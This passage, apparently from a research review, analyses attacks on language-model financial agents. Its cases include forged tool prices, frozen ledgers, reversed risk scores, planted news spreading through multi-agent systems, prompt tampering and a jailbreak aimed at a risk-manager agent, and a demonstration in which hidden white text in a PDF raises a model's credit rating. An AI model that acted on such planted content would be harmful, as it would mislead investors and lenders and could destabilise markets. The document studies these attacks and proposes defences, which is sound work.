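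Reversed instructions affected the adaptive agent much more than the procedural agent. The adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly its whole portfolio in one stock. Fees and slippage would have made its result worse. The procedural agent's return fell by only about a third of a percentage point. That drop could be chance, because there is only one figure per condition and the agent's volatility was 9.3% in one clean run and 5.7% in another.

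### Forged prices and staged prices

In another TradeTrap attack, a compromised tool server works normally until a chosen date, then returns false prices. On 22 October it reported Microsoft at $200, down 61%, and Apple at $100, down 60%. The agent treated the drops as discounts and spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft and nine Apple shares. The next day the server reported a recovery to about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything to lock in its gains.

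Both decisions make sense at the prices the agent received. But at the prices before the invented crash, the 14 shares would have cost about $4,800, roughly twice the agent's cash. A broker fills an order at the market price, not the forged price the agent read, so in a real account the purchase would have needed borrowed money or failed.

Staged trades, like spoofed orders, can distort a price without any break-in. In decentralised finance, programs on a blockchain lend and trade without a bank or broker, and they get outside prices from a service called an oracle. On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used staged trades against Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. He sold futures on more than 400 million MNGO, the platform's own token, from one account he controlled to another, when the token was worth about four cents. He bought MNGO heavily on the three exchanges that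 supplied the oracle's price, and the price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour.

Every ten-cent rise in the MNGO price added more than $40 million to the paper value of the account that had bought the futures. Mango's program accepted that gain as collateral, so Eisenberg could borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. When the price collapsed, the collateral lost its value and the platform could not recover the loans from it. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement with the platform's users.

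Eisenberg directed the trades seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No language model took part, and Mango's lending rules were ordinary code. An agent with a price tool would be exposed to the same manipulation, because the oracle accurately reported prices at which people really traded. A signature on the feed would have been valid, and a comparison of the three exchanges would have shown that their prices agreed, since Eisenberg was buying on all of them.

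Whether a staged price counts as a false statement also mattered in court. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Eisenberg in January 2023, and a jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge overturned the verdict, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false representation to the platform.

### Steady scores under altered prices

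*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on altered cryptocurrency prices, from the small open model Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It presented real price histories in four versions. The baseline is unaltered. The noisy version adds random errors, typically about 2% of the price, and occasional jumps in trading volume to three times the normal level. The third adds false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range but does not keep going. The adversarial version plants signals that common strategies follow, such as a short-term average price rising above a long-term one, which many traders read as a reason to buy.

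The score combines total return (35%), return relative to volatility (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and a penalty for drawdown (15%). Grok 4.1 Fast and six smaller models form the steady group.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | False breakouts | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steady models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
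| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Yuan and colleagues say that the seven steady models score about 33 and vary by less than one point, though their detailed results show slightly larger differences, up to 1.7 points for one model. A reader who looked only at the change between clean and altered prices would rank these seven among the most robust models in the test.

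The seven models probably traded very little. An agent that never trades has no return, no winning trades and no drawdown, so its score is the same whatever prices it receives. The models differ greatly in size and ability, but their scores are within about a point of each other, which suggests that 33 is roughly the score for doing very little. Yuan and colleagues guess that the models traded rarely or bought once and held, and call the result robustness through inaction. The small differences in score suggest that the models did hold something, since complete inactivity would give identical scores.

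The same problem affects success rates computed against a clean baseline, as in the fake-news tests of agents that already owned the stock. An agent that ignores its data makes the same decision with or without the attack, so attacks on it have a success rate of zero. A tester can detect such an agent by adding a genuine signal that should change its decision, such as a real price collapse, and checking whether it reacts. Publishing the number of trades beside each score would also help.

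Gemma 3, one of the five models that did trade, lost 28 points to random noise but only about 8 to adversarial signals designed to mislead it, although Yuan and colleagues call it the most exploitable model. It still ranks first in crypto trading, with a combined score of 51.7, because the clean version counts for 40% of the total. GPT-4o did better on false breakouts and adversarial signals than on clean prices. The test had six crypto tasks and one run per model, so luck may explain much of this, and the small changes for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are weak evidence that those models resist manipulation.

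### Errors in the agent's own ledger

Prices change every day, so an agent may recover from a false one when the feed returns to normal. An error in its own ledger can last much longer. A similar error appeared during TradeTrap's price attack, although nobody had altered the agent's records. On 24 October, the day after it had sold everything, the agent reasoned as though it still owned nine Apple shares and decided to do nothing. The mistake came from the model, and a single episode can't show that the false prices caused it.

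A wrong entry can compound. In an invented example, an owner tells an agent to hold 20 shares of a stock whose price stays at $100. The account contains 20 shares and $8,000 in cash, but the ledger shows zero shares every time the agent reads it.

| Decision (illustrative) | Shares in the ledger | Order | True shares | True cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 20 | $8,000 |
| 1 | 0 | Buy 20 | 40 | $6,000 |
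| 2 | 0 | Buy 20 | 60 | $4,000 |
| 3 | 0 | Buy 20 | 80 | $2,000 |
| 4 | 0 | Buy 20 | 100 | $0 |

Every order is correct for the figure in the ledger. After four of them the whole account is in one stock, and a 10% fall in the price costs $1,000 instead of $200. In general, if $T$ is the number of shares the owner wants, $r_n$ the number in the ledger at decision $n$, and $h_n$ the true number before that decision, then

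$$h_{n+1} = h_n + (T - r_n)$$

With a correct ledger, the recorded holding $r_n$ equals the true holding $h_n$, and the agent reaches its target $T$ at once. With a frozen ledger, $T - r_n$ never shrinks, so the agent repeats the same wrong order. A single forged sale does less harm. If the agent holds its target of 20 shares and somebody adds a false sale of 20 shares to a working ledger, the agent buys 20 more. The ledger then shows 20 again, and the agent stops while actually holding 40. The error persists, but it grows only if the forger adds another entry.

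TradeTrap's results broadly fit this difference. Its forged trades appeared at intervals and recorded sales of existing holdings, with the proceeds moved into other stocks. Their times and prices were plausible. Returns fell substantially, but Yan and colleagues describe a slow drift with no sudden collapse. The false holdings, which were frozen values as in the table above, produced the extreme case of a 61% loss.

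Yan and colleagues concluded from that loss that procedural agents resist bad information but are highly vulnerable to a corrupted state. The experiment does not support the comparison, because the two agents received opposite false data about their holdings. The adaptive agent always saw zero shares of the target stock, so it kept buying in a rising market and earned more than in its clean run. The procedural agent always saw shares that it did not have and kept selling them. Because the backtest allowed short selling, the agent built up an ever larger bet that the price would fall.

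What stops the agent also depends on whether the false data leads it to buy or to sell short. Buying ends when the cash runs out. Short selling brings in cash, so the procedural agent's cash balance rose while the account's net value fell from $5,000 to $1,929. Its positions averaged about 6.5 times its capital. An ordinary US margin account limits stock positions to about twice the owner's equity, so a real broker would probably have intervened much earlier. A position limit in the operator's code would also stop the sequence, but Wang and Saxena found no such limit outside the model in any of the seven academic trading designs with released code.

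The agent that lost 61% still had a positive Sharpe ratio, 1.98. The Sharpe ratio, a standard gauge of a strategy's quality, measures return relative to volatility. It uses the average of daily returns, which can be positive after wild swings even when the account has lost most of its value. An operator who watched only the Sharpe ratio would have thought the strategy was healthy.

### Investment advice from altered risk scores

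A performance measure can miss the effects of falsified data if it doesn't measure what the data changed. *Sell Me This Stock*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, replayed 23-turn conversations between investors and an advisory agent, running each of eight models through every conversation once with clean tool data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the agents recommended stocks that did not match the investor's stated risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns, but the standard quality score hardly changed.

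The details come from *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version with seven models. It used ten investors and ten stocks, each stock with a risk score from 1 (Procter & Gamble and Verizon) to 5 (Tesla). Investors with low risk tolerance should receive stocks scored at most 2, and those with moderate tolerance at most 3. The manipulated tool reversed the scale, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4. It also made risky stocks look less volatile and safe ones more volatile, added false headlines that supported the change, and listed a risky leveraged fund as safe. Wu and colleagues describe this as a deliberately extreme stress test.

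In one conversation, a cautious investor with debts asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 for stock recommendations. With both clean and manipulated data, the agent correctly looks for stocks with a score of 2 or less. With the clean data it recommends Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With the manipulated data it recommends 3M, Amazon and Simon Property Group, which all have a true score of 4.

The quality score is NDCG, a common measure of ranked lists. It adds up a relevance grade $rel(k)$ for the stock in each position $k$, counts lower positions less, and divides by the best possible total:

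$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}},\qquad \mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{k}\frac{rel(k)}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

The grades come from an expert ranking that is the same for every investor. Amazon and Verizon have similar grades, so replacing Verizon with Amazon for a cautious investor barely lowers the score. Claude's average score fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.723. When Wu and colleagues gave a grade of zero to any stock that was too risky for the investor, the manipulated sessions had only 51% to 74% of the clean sessions' quality, depending on the model.

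The baseline for the 65% to 99% range is high. In the earlier version, clean sessions produced mismatched advice in 46% to 78% of turns. Claude's rate was 78% without manipulation and 93% with it. A turn counts as mismatched if even one recommended stock is too risky. Only four of the ten stocks suit a cautious investor, so any list of five fails for that investor. The investors in these conversations also often choose riskier stocks than their stated tolerance allows, and the agent follows them.

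In the opening turn, before the investor had asked for anything risky, nine of Claude's ten lists matched the investor's risk tolerance when the data was clean, and none did when it was manipulated. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of the false scores' effect than the headline range, which also reflects the investors' own choices.

Some of the damage could build up through memory, because the agent updates its notes on the investor's goals and risk tolerance after each turn and reads them at the next. In one manipulated conversation, Claude raised an investor's recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate at the third turn, partly because its own earlier lists had contained Amazon and Simon Property. In the clean session, the same investor's recorded tolerance was still low. But memory explains little of the total damage, since mismatched advice still appeared in 95% of turns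 when the researchers reset the notes to their clean version at every turn and manipulated only the current data.

Wu and colleagues' data give only weak support to their claim that false headlines alone are enough to change the agent's advice. With correct risk scores and false headlines, Claude gave mismatched advice in 78.7% of turns, against 78.3% in clean sessions. Its lists differed from the clean ones by 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1, but when the researchers repeated clean sessions with the models they accessed through an online service, including Claude, the lists differed by 0.174 to 0.230. The headline effect is therefore no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. False headlines may have little effect on an agent that filters by a numerical score, as long as the score is correct.

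Changing the risk score by one point was enough to cause harm. Claude gave mismatched advice in 94% of turns with such changes, which a monitor misses if it tolerates a one-point difference from a reference value. The agents rarely questioned the data. In about 5 of 230 turns, Claude's reasoning noted that the scale was reversed, but Claude then gave more weight to the altered volatility figures than to this doubt. More often, when Claude cited Tesla's false score of 1, it described 1 as the highest risk, keeping the number but reversing the scale's meaning.

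In *Sell Me This Stock*, asking the model to verify its own answer failed because the check read the same manipulated data. Comparing the data with what the model already knew about each stock flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns for one leading model, but the advice stayed just as unsuitable. *Sell Me This Stock* therefore recommends checking each recommendation against a source the agent cannot influence. Such a check could reject Amazon for the cautious investor even if the agent's tool gave the stock a score of 2.

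## One false item read by many agents

The agents in the altered-data tests each worked alone, but a false headline usually reaches more than one agent. If a system splits the decision among several agents, those working between the agent that reads the headline and the agent that places the order might notice that the headline is false. Thousands of agents with different owners may also read the same headline within minutes, and if they all sell, each sale lowers the price that the others get.

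### From analyst to trader

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena sent false facts through three arrangements of agents, each ending with the same trader agent. In the linear arrangement, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts (for company fundamentals, price indicators and sentiment) report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. In the peer debate, three analysts write separate assessments, discuss them over two rounds and give the trader the full record. Wang and Saxena call both the linear arrangement and the star "hierarchical", so their claim that hierarchy protects an agent covers two arrangements with quite different results.

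This test used one text per technique on eight stocks, with five runs each. It counted a success only when the action changed, not just the number of shares, so the single agent's 75% is not comparable with the 62% from the main test.

| Planted text | Single agent | Linear | Star | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dramatic event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Claimed sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
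| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several invented sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Mean** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |
| Mean against the arrangement's own baseline | 75% | 31% | 10% | 84% |

All rows except the last compare each decision with what the single agent would have done without the attack. The last row compares it with what the same arrangement of agents would have done without the attack. This is a fairer test, and it makes peer debate look worse than using one agent.

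In every run of all three arrangements, at least one intermediate agent repeated the invented story in its output. The arrangements differed in what the trader did next. Wang and Saxena argue that the star's aggregator sets the story against the other analysts' views and gives the trader a hedged summary, while debating analysts reach an apparent consensus that the trader then follows. This explanation fits the results, but the trader also reads far more text in the debate than in the star, and they did not test the two effects separately.

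The star's 9% may also make it look more resistant than it is. On seven of the eight stocks, the clean decision was not to trade, so some of its resistance may be inactivity, as with the steady models in the cryptocurrency tests. Wang and Saxena found that the star was no more passive than the single agent on ordinary news and made the same clean decision on all eight stocks. But they did not give it genuine news that should cause a trade. If a company's chief executive really were arrested, its price indicators and accounts would not confirm the news in the first few minutes, so the aggregator might hedge a true report as it hedges a false one. Their estimate of roughly 0% false positives for the star does not cover this case.

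### A campaign of planted posts

A forger may also post repeatedly. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false posts in the social-media feed of a system that ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares over November 2021. The system had three analysts (social media, news and fundamentals), a coordinator that combined their views, a risk controller and an agent that placed orders. The researchers varied the share of false posts among those reaching the social analyst from 15% to 75%, and assumed that the false posts had already got past any filter.

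They measured how far each agent's numerical forecast moved. For one stock over $T$ decisions, the belief shift is

$$\mathrm{BSS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t^{\text{attack}}-f_t^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $f_t$ is the forecast at decision $t$, and a negative value means that the agent became more pessimistic. When every planted post was bearish, the social analyst's forecast shifted by −0.78 at the lowest dose and −1.41 at the highest. The coordinator's shifted by −0.41 and −0.59, so roughly half of the error passed through.

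The researchers also ran a single agent that read all three feeds itself and a version with two coordinators that consulted each other. The table gives the change in the month's return, in percentage points.

| False share of posts | Single agent | One coordinator | Two coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 45% | −5.7 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| 75% | −5.4 | −4.4 | −1.4 |

The single agent lost about as much at the lowest dose of false posts as at the highest. One coordinator protected the system well against a few false posts but poorly against many.

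A coordinator can amplify an error as well as reduce it. Sua and colleagues emphasise that it damps the effect of one-sided posts, which are the more likely form of attack. But in their table, when the planted posts were bullish or bearish at random, the coordinator's forecast moved further than the social analyst's at every dose, for example +0.36 against +0.28 at the highest. The effect on returns was small and slightly positive.

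The size of the losses is specific to that month, because the same bearish posts could have saved money in a month when prices fell. The researchers argue that testing more stocks and months would only narrow the uncertainty. That may be true of the forecasts but not of the returns.

### Attacks on each role

Some researchers give the attacker more access. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests a separate attack on each agent role, using six large technology stocks. The attacks fed analysts false data and injected instructions, gave researcher agents persuasive false arguments, replaced the trader's objective, and used a jailbreak (text designed to get a model to break its rules) on the risk manager. Every role was vulnerable, and attacks on one agent's prompt affected later decisions.

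*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) applies the same attacks to four arrangements of agents (linear, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) and groups the attacks by the attacker's level of access. One attacker can only plant content on web pages that the analysts read. The other tampers with the prompt of an agent inside the system, and the attacks on the researchers, trader and risk manager work this way. According to Wang and Saxena, no arrangement is inherently robust.

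This is compatible with the star's 9%. An attacker who can only post news has to get a story past the aggregator, but one who can rewrite the risk manager's prompt can disable an agent meant to stop the story. Separate agents therefore help against outsiders but are poor protection against anyone with access to the system.

### Fifteen designs that share their inputs

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* contains the most complete evidence on the wider market. Wang and Saxena built a rating scheme called FARSIGHT and applied it to 15 academic trading designs selected from 127 candidate papers. Four ratings concern market stress: whether a design detects a coming crash, reacts quickly, contains losses and recovers afterwards. The other five cover its information sources, instructions, tools and memory, and the harm that a compromised agent could do to others.

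Of the 60 stress ratings, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for the language model, and none described a system that both records where news came from and requires a second source. The security ratings were a little better, with nine of 75 giving full credit, but all nine were for designs that lacked the feature under attack, such as long-term memory. A rating of no credit means the paper does not describe the control, though the system might still have it.

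Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspected the code of the seven designs that had released it, three times each, and its ratings matched those for the papers in 39 of 63 cases. Code scored better in 21 cases, ten of them largely because the released software cannot place orders. That protection disappears when a user connects the software to a broker. Code scored worse in three cases, all for QuantAgent, whose release lacks the risk agent and stop-loss (an automatic sale at a set loss) that its paper describes. The model could see the paper ratings, so the agreement may partly reflect anchoring.

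In the released StockAgent simulation, where many agents trade with each other, a false claim can spread without any outside news source. Each agent's forum post goes unfiltered into the other agents' prompts the next day, and the market price is the price of the last trade. One compromised agent can therefore mislead the rest through what it posts or buys.

The designs also resemble one another. Fourteen of the 15 read news, and 12 report using a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, although some of the released code now runs on newer models. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena argue that human traders used to disagree about false reports, so some would still buy, and that agents using the same feeds and the same few models remove that disagreement. The paper does not measure this herding. In a study Wang and Saxena cite of more than 350 language models, when two models were both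 wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Switching vendors may therefore add less variety than an operator expects.

### Three models and four old hoaxes

Wang and Saxena next measured how similarly three 2026 models behave: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and could buy, sell or hold. They varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, and whether the shares had just been bought or were already 3% below their purchase price. Half the cases included an unsourced headline saying the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

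DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77%. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Without a headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded, Gemini often bought after a fall, and DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when a losing position had just dropped another 6%.

The researchers then replayed four hoaxes, each attributed to the same source as in the original. The hoaxes were the Emulex press release, the AP tweet, a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a fake 2022 tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly.

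| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, without Obama's name | almost none | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | almost none | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

On the AP and Pentagon items, Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those it wrote that the report needed confirmation. It did not show this caution with the press release, and usually did not with the unsourced headline. All three hoaxes that Luna declined to act on had spread through social media, so a tweet may make it more cautious than a missing source does.

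Gemini's result on the AP tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. The version used for the table refers only to "the President". With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous case from its training data, which would not help against a new hoax.

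### A market with 400 sellers

To find out what such decisions do to a price, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single stock whose true value stays at $100. Each second, the price changes according to

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\lambda_t F_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $F_t$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, $\lambda_t$ is the price change per share, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random movement. The price impact $\lambda_t$ starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the market becomes volatile. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

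Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, the time the researchers measured for TradingAgents, a popular open-source design. The agents' decisions are staggered, so their orders arrive throughout a four-minute window. They follow the selling probabilities measured for one of the three models, and any agent that sells uses a single order.

The fake SEC headline appeared after ten minutes. With no agents in the market, it lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs. This rose to 30% of runs with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more, and the other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point and recovered within minutes. By then the agents had sold 63% of their owners' shares at prices at least 5% below value.

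In the model, the price falls further when shares are sold faster. Under steady selling, it falls until the value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them, so the fall in dollars is roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 a second, which gives a predicted fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall is 2.6%. About 373 of the 400 agents receive the headline, and together they sell 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, which gives a predicted fall of about $5.80. The simulated fall is deeper because 300-share orders sometimes bunch together, and volatility then increases their impact.

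The agents can also worsen a fall that no forger caused. The same ten-minute sale of 120,000 shares caused a 6.7% fall when 400 DeepSeek agents were present, because they sold as their positions lost money. A larger sale, modelled on the flash crash of 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with them. Luna agents had no effect on either fall, since they do not trade on price changes alone.

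### Why the exchange pause did not start

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. They tested the fake headline with 200 and 400 agents on each of three models, running each combination 50 times. None of the 300 runs triggered the pause.

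The limit moves with the price. Before the headline, the average is $100 and the lower limit is $95. If the price then slides evenly to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average falls to $96.80 and the limit to $91.96, so a trade at $92 is still allowed. A sudden drop to $92 would have hit the limit. The rule still slightly reduced the average fall, from 9.6% to 8.2% with DeepSeek agents, because it blocks trades at the lowest prices even when no pause follows.

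### What the halt and the loss limits did

The researchers tested three controls that the published designs lacked. The first is a halt that ordinary code enforces without using the model. It blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal movement. The second is a set of hard limits that cap a position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading after it loses 3% of a full position. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

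This table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Ordinary large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt outside the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
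| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt provided most of the protection against the fake headline. The first sales triggered it, and it froze the remaining orders before they reached the market. Hard limits stop an agent only after it has lost money, and 6% of headline runs still crashed with hard limits alone. The limits were more useful in the other two cases, where the agents sold because their positions were already losing money.

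In the simulation, requiring a second source worked perfectly against the headline, but only because the researchers assumed no second source existed. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if another outlet copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the halt and the hard limits prevented those crashes.

A loss limit must stop the agent rather than sell its shares. When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss order at the same 3%, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of forced sales triggered the next.

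The halt can also stop trading when there has been no shock. In an hour without one, it stopped DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini's own purchases move the price. A looser threshold of five standard deviations reduced these false halts to 0.2 and 1.5. A halt could also trap owners in a stock that has really lost value. In a test where the true value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

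### Which assumptions drive the crash

The crash depends mainly on how many shares reach the market at once compared with how many the value traders will buy. Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time and counted the headline runs that crashed.

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 92% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |
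| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |

Letting agents decide at different intervals changes the result most. It is also the most realistic of these settings, because separate owners do not run their agents on a common schedule. The crash returned in 97% of runs with 600 such agents. Mixing models barely helped, since all three sell on this headline. The market crashed just as often when the researchers replaced the stored probabilities with 10,003 live calls to Luna.

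The size of the accounts matters too. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and a market five times as deep needed 1,500 agents to crash. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, more than 17 times the average balance of those accounts. The 1,500 agents would together hold $45 million of one stock, almost a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. A crash in a widely traded stock would therefore require agents to manage much more money in total, or to have larger accounts.

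The simulation's value traders never believe the headline and never run out of money, which makes its market more stable than the real one was during the Emulex hoax. But nobody in the simulation denies the story, and the agents can't check it, which has the opposite effect.

The test of single models also leaves a gap between the two levels. Wang and Saxena gave DeepSeek and Luna a prompt that imitated a team of analysts and a risk manager. Both models still usually sold, and Wang and Saxena inferred that any design ending in one trader would react the same way. But their own star arrangement, which also ended in one trader, resisted 91% of attacks. The star used separate agents, whereas the imitation put the whole team into one prompt. Nobody has yet simulated a market full of star systems.

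### Official warnings about correlated trading

Officials have raised the same concern in more general terms. Wang and Saxena cite a June 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, in which Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, that institutions using common models and data may act alike.

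In the same month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins. Their letter, led by Representatives Foster and Sherman, contained 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokers, with answers due by 31 July.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The orders in the simulated crash would probably pass these checks, because each agent sells only 300 shares that its owner already has. The danger comes from hundreds of these sales arriving together, possibly through several brokers, none of which would see all the orders. A halt based on the market price can work without that information, because the price already reflects everyone's sales.

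## Forged loan documents and credit records

A forged loan file misleads one lender about one borrower, so the fraud doesn't show up in a falling share price. The lender usually finds out months later, when the borrower stops paying. Researchers have studied loan agents much less than trading agents, and the main benchmark mostly measures whether a persuasive user can talk an agent into breaking a rule.

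### What the applicant controls

An agent that reviews a personal loan application compares the stated income with the payslips and bank statements the applicant uploaded. It requests a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and repayment histories, and looks up any collateral in a registry. Then it approves the loan, refuses it or passes the file to a person. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. Three turn the raw data into a profile, others weigh risk against reward, and a last one decides. The later agents work from the profile, so if the first three accept a false income, the later ones use it in their calculations.

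| Item in the file | Who controls it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | The applicant | Invented identity, inflated income, missing debts |
| Payslips and bank statements | The applicant, who uploads them | Altered figures, invented documents that agree with each other, hidden text addressed to the model |
| Messages and letters | The applicant, or somebody posing as a colleague or employer | False claim that a check is complete |
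| Credit bureau report | The bureau, using lenders' data | Real repayment history of an invented person |
| Collateral registry | The registry, using lenders' filings | No entry for an earlier pledge of the same asset |

The last two rows are harder to falsify, but a patient forger can do it indirectly, by borrowing and repaying small sums in the name of an invented person. The credit bureau then accurately records payments by someone who doesn't exist. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) retells a case that the Federal Reserve used in 2019 to illustrate synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals combine personal details to fabricate a person or company. The criminals in that case created more than 7,000 identities and obtained more than 25,000 credit cards, and the confirmed losses exceeded $200 million.

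Altering a payslip takes little effort. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines whether people who check such documents professionally notice the changes. The study cites other 2026 work that tests detectors on AI-altered financial forms and AI-generated receipts, so material for testing agents now exists too.

### Comparing documents that are all genuine

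A forger who raises the salary on a payslip must also raise the deposits on the bank statement, so comparing the two is an obvious defence. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) measures how well models make such comparisons in cases without forgery. It uses 47 questions that users had asked a working mortgage chatbot, such as whether the payroll deposits match the employer named in the application. Each question has four generated cases, each with 60 days of bank transactions and a standard US application profile.

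Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. When Toles and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each transaction they listed and kept only those with the top rating, Gemini's score rose to 83.6%. They also found that ten of Gemini's 36 wrong answers to questions about lists of transactions came from failing to match amounts. In one kind of case, Gemini accepted rent payments that added up to more than the application declared, a discrepancy that a careless forger would leave.

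Running the check twice would help less than a lender might hope, because Gemini's mistakes came mostly from stable misunderstandings and rarely from chance. After getting a question wrong on one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong on a second set with the same correct answer as it was after getting it right.

Agreement between documents from one applicant is weak evidence that any of them is genuine, because a careful forger would make them match. Toles and colleagues' test generator edits the bank statement until it gives a chosen answer, then updates the application to match, and a forger could write the same program.

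Honest applicants can also come under suspicion. When asked which deposits could have come from abroad, the seven models flagged 15.7% of transfers from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. Four models flagged every transfer from an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese name written in its own script. A lender that relied on these flags and treated foreign money as a warning sign would question applicants because of their payers' names.

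MASCA's agents have a similar problem with the overall decision. The best version correctly classified 60% of 200 applicants as good or bad risks. When Jajoo and colleagues switched the recorded gender from male to female, 14 of 115 decisions changed. A test of forged files on such a system would need a control that changes an irrelevant field. Otherwise, some changes caused by ordinary instability would be counted as successful forgeries.

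### Text that only the model receives

A document can also contain text that a human reviewer does not see. *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis*, an undated demonstration by the software-security company Snyk, uses a mock banking app. When a customer uploads a financial statement as a PDF, a program extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and sends it to GPT-3.5 Turbo for a one-word credit rating. The model rated one statement "poor" and an identical-looking copy "excellent" because the copy contained white text on a white background.

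The planted text combined all three kinds of falsehood. It included false facts (an invented endorsement from a bank manager and an invented savings figure), an instruction to award the top rating, and a fake official system update that named the manager as having approved the decision. The demonstration therefore can't show which part changed the rating. Snyk also used an old model at a setting that makes answers quite random, and gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but provides little evidence of how often it would work on a current model.

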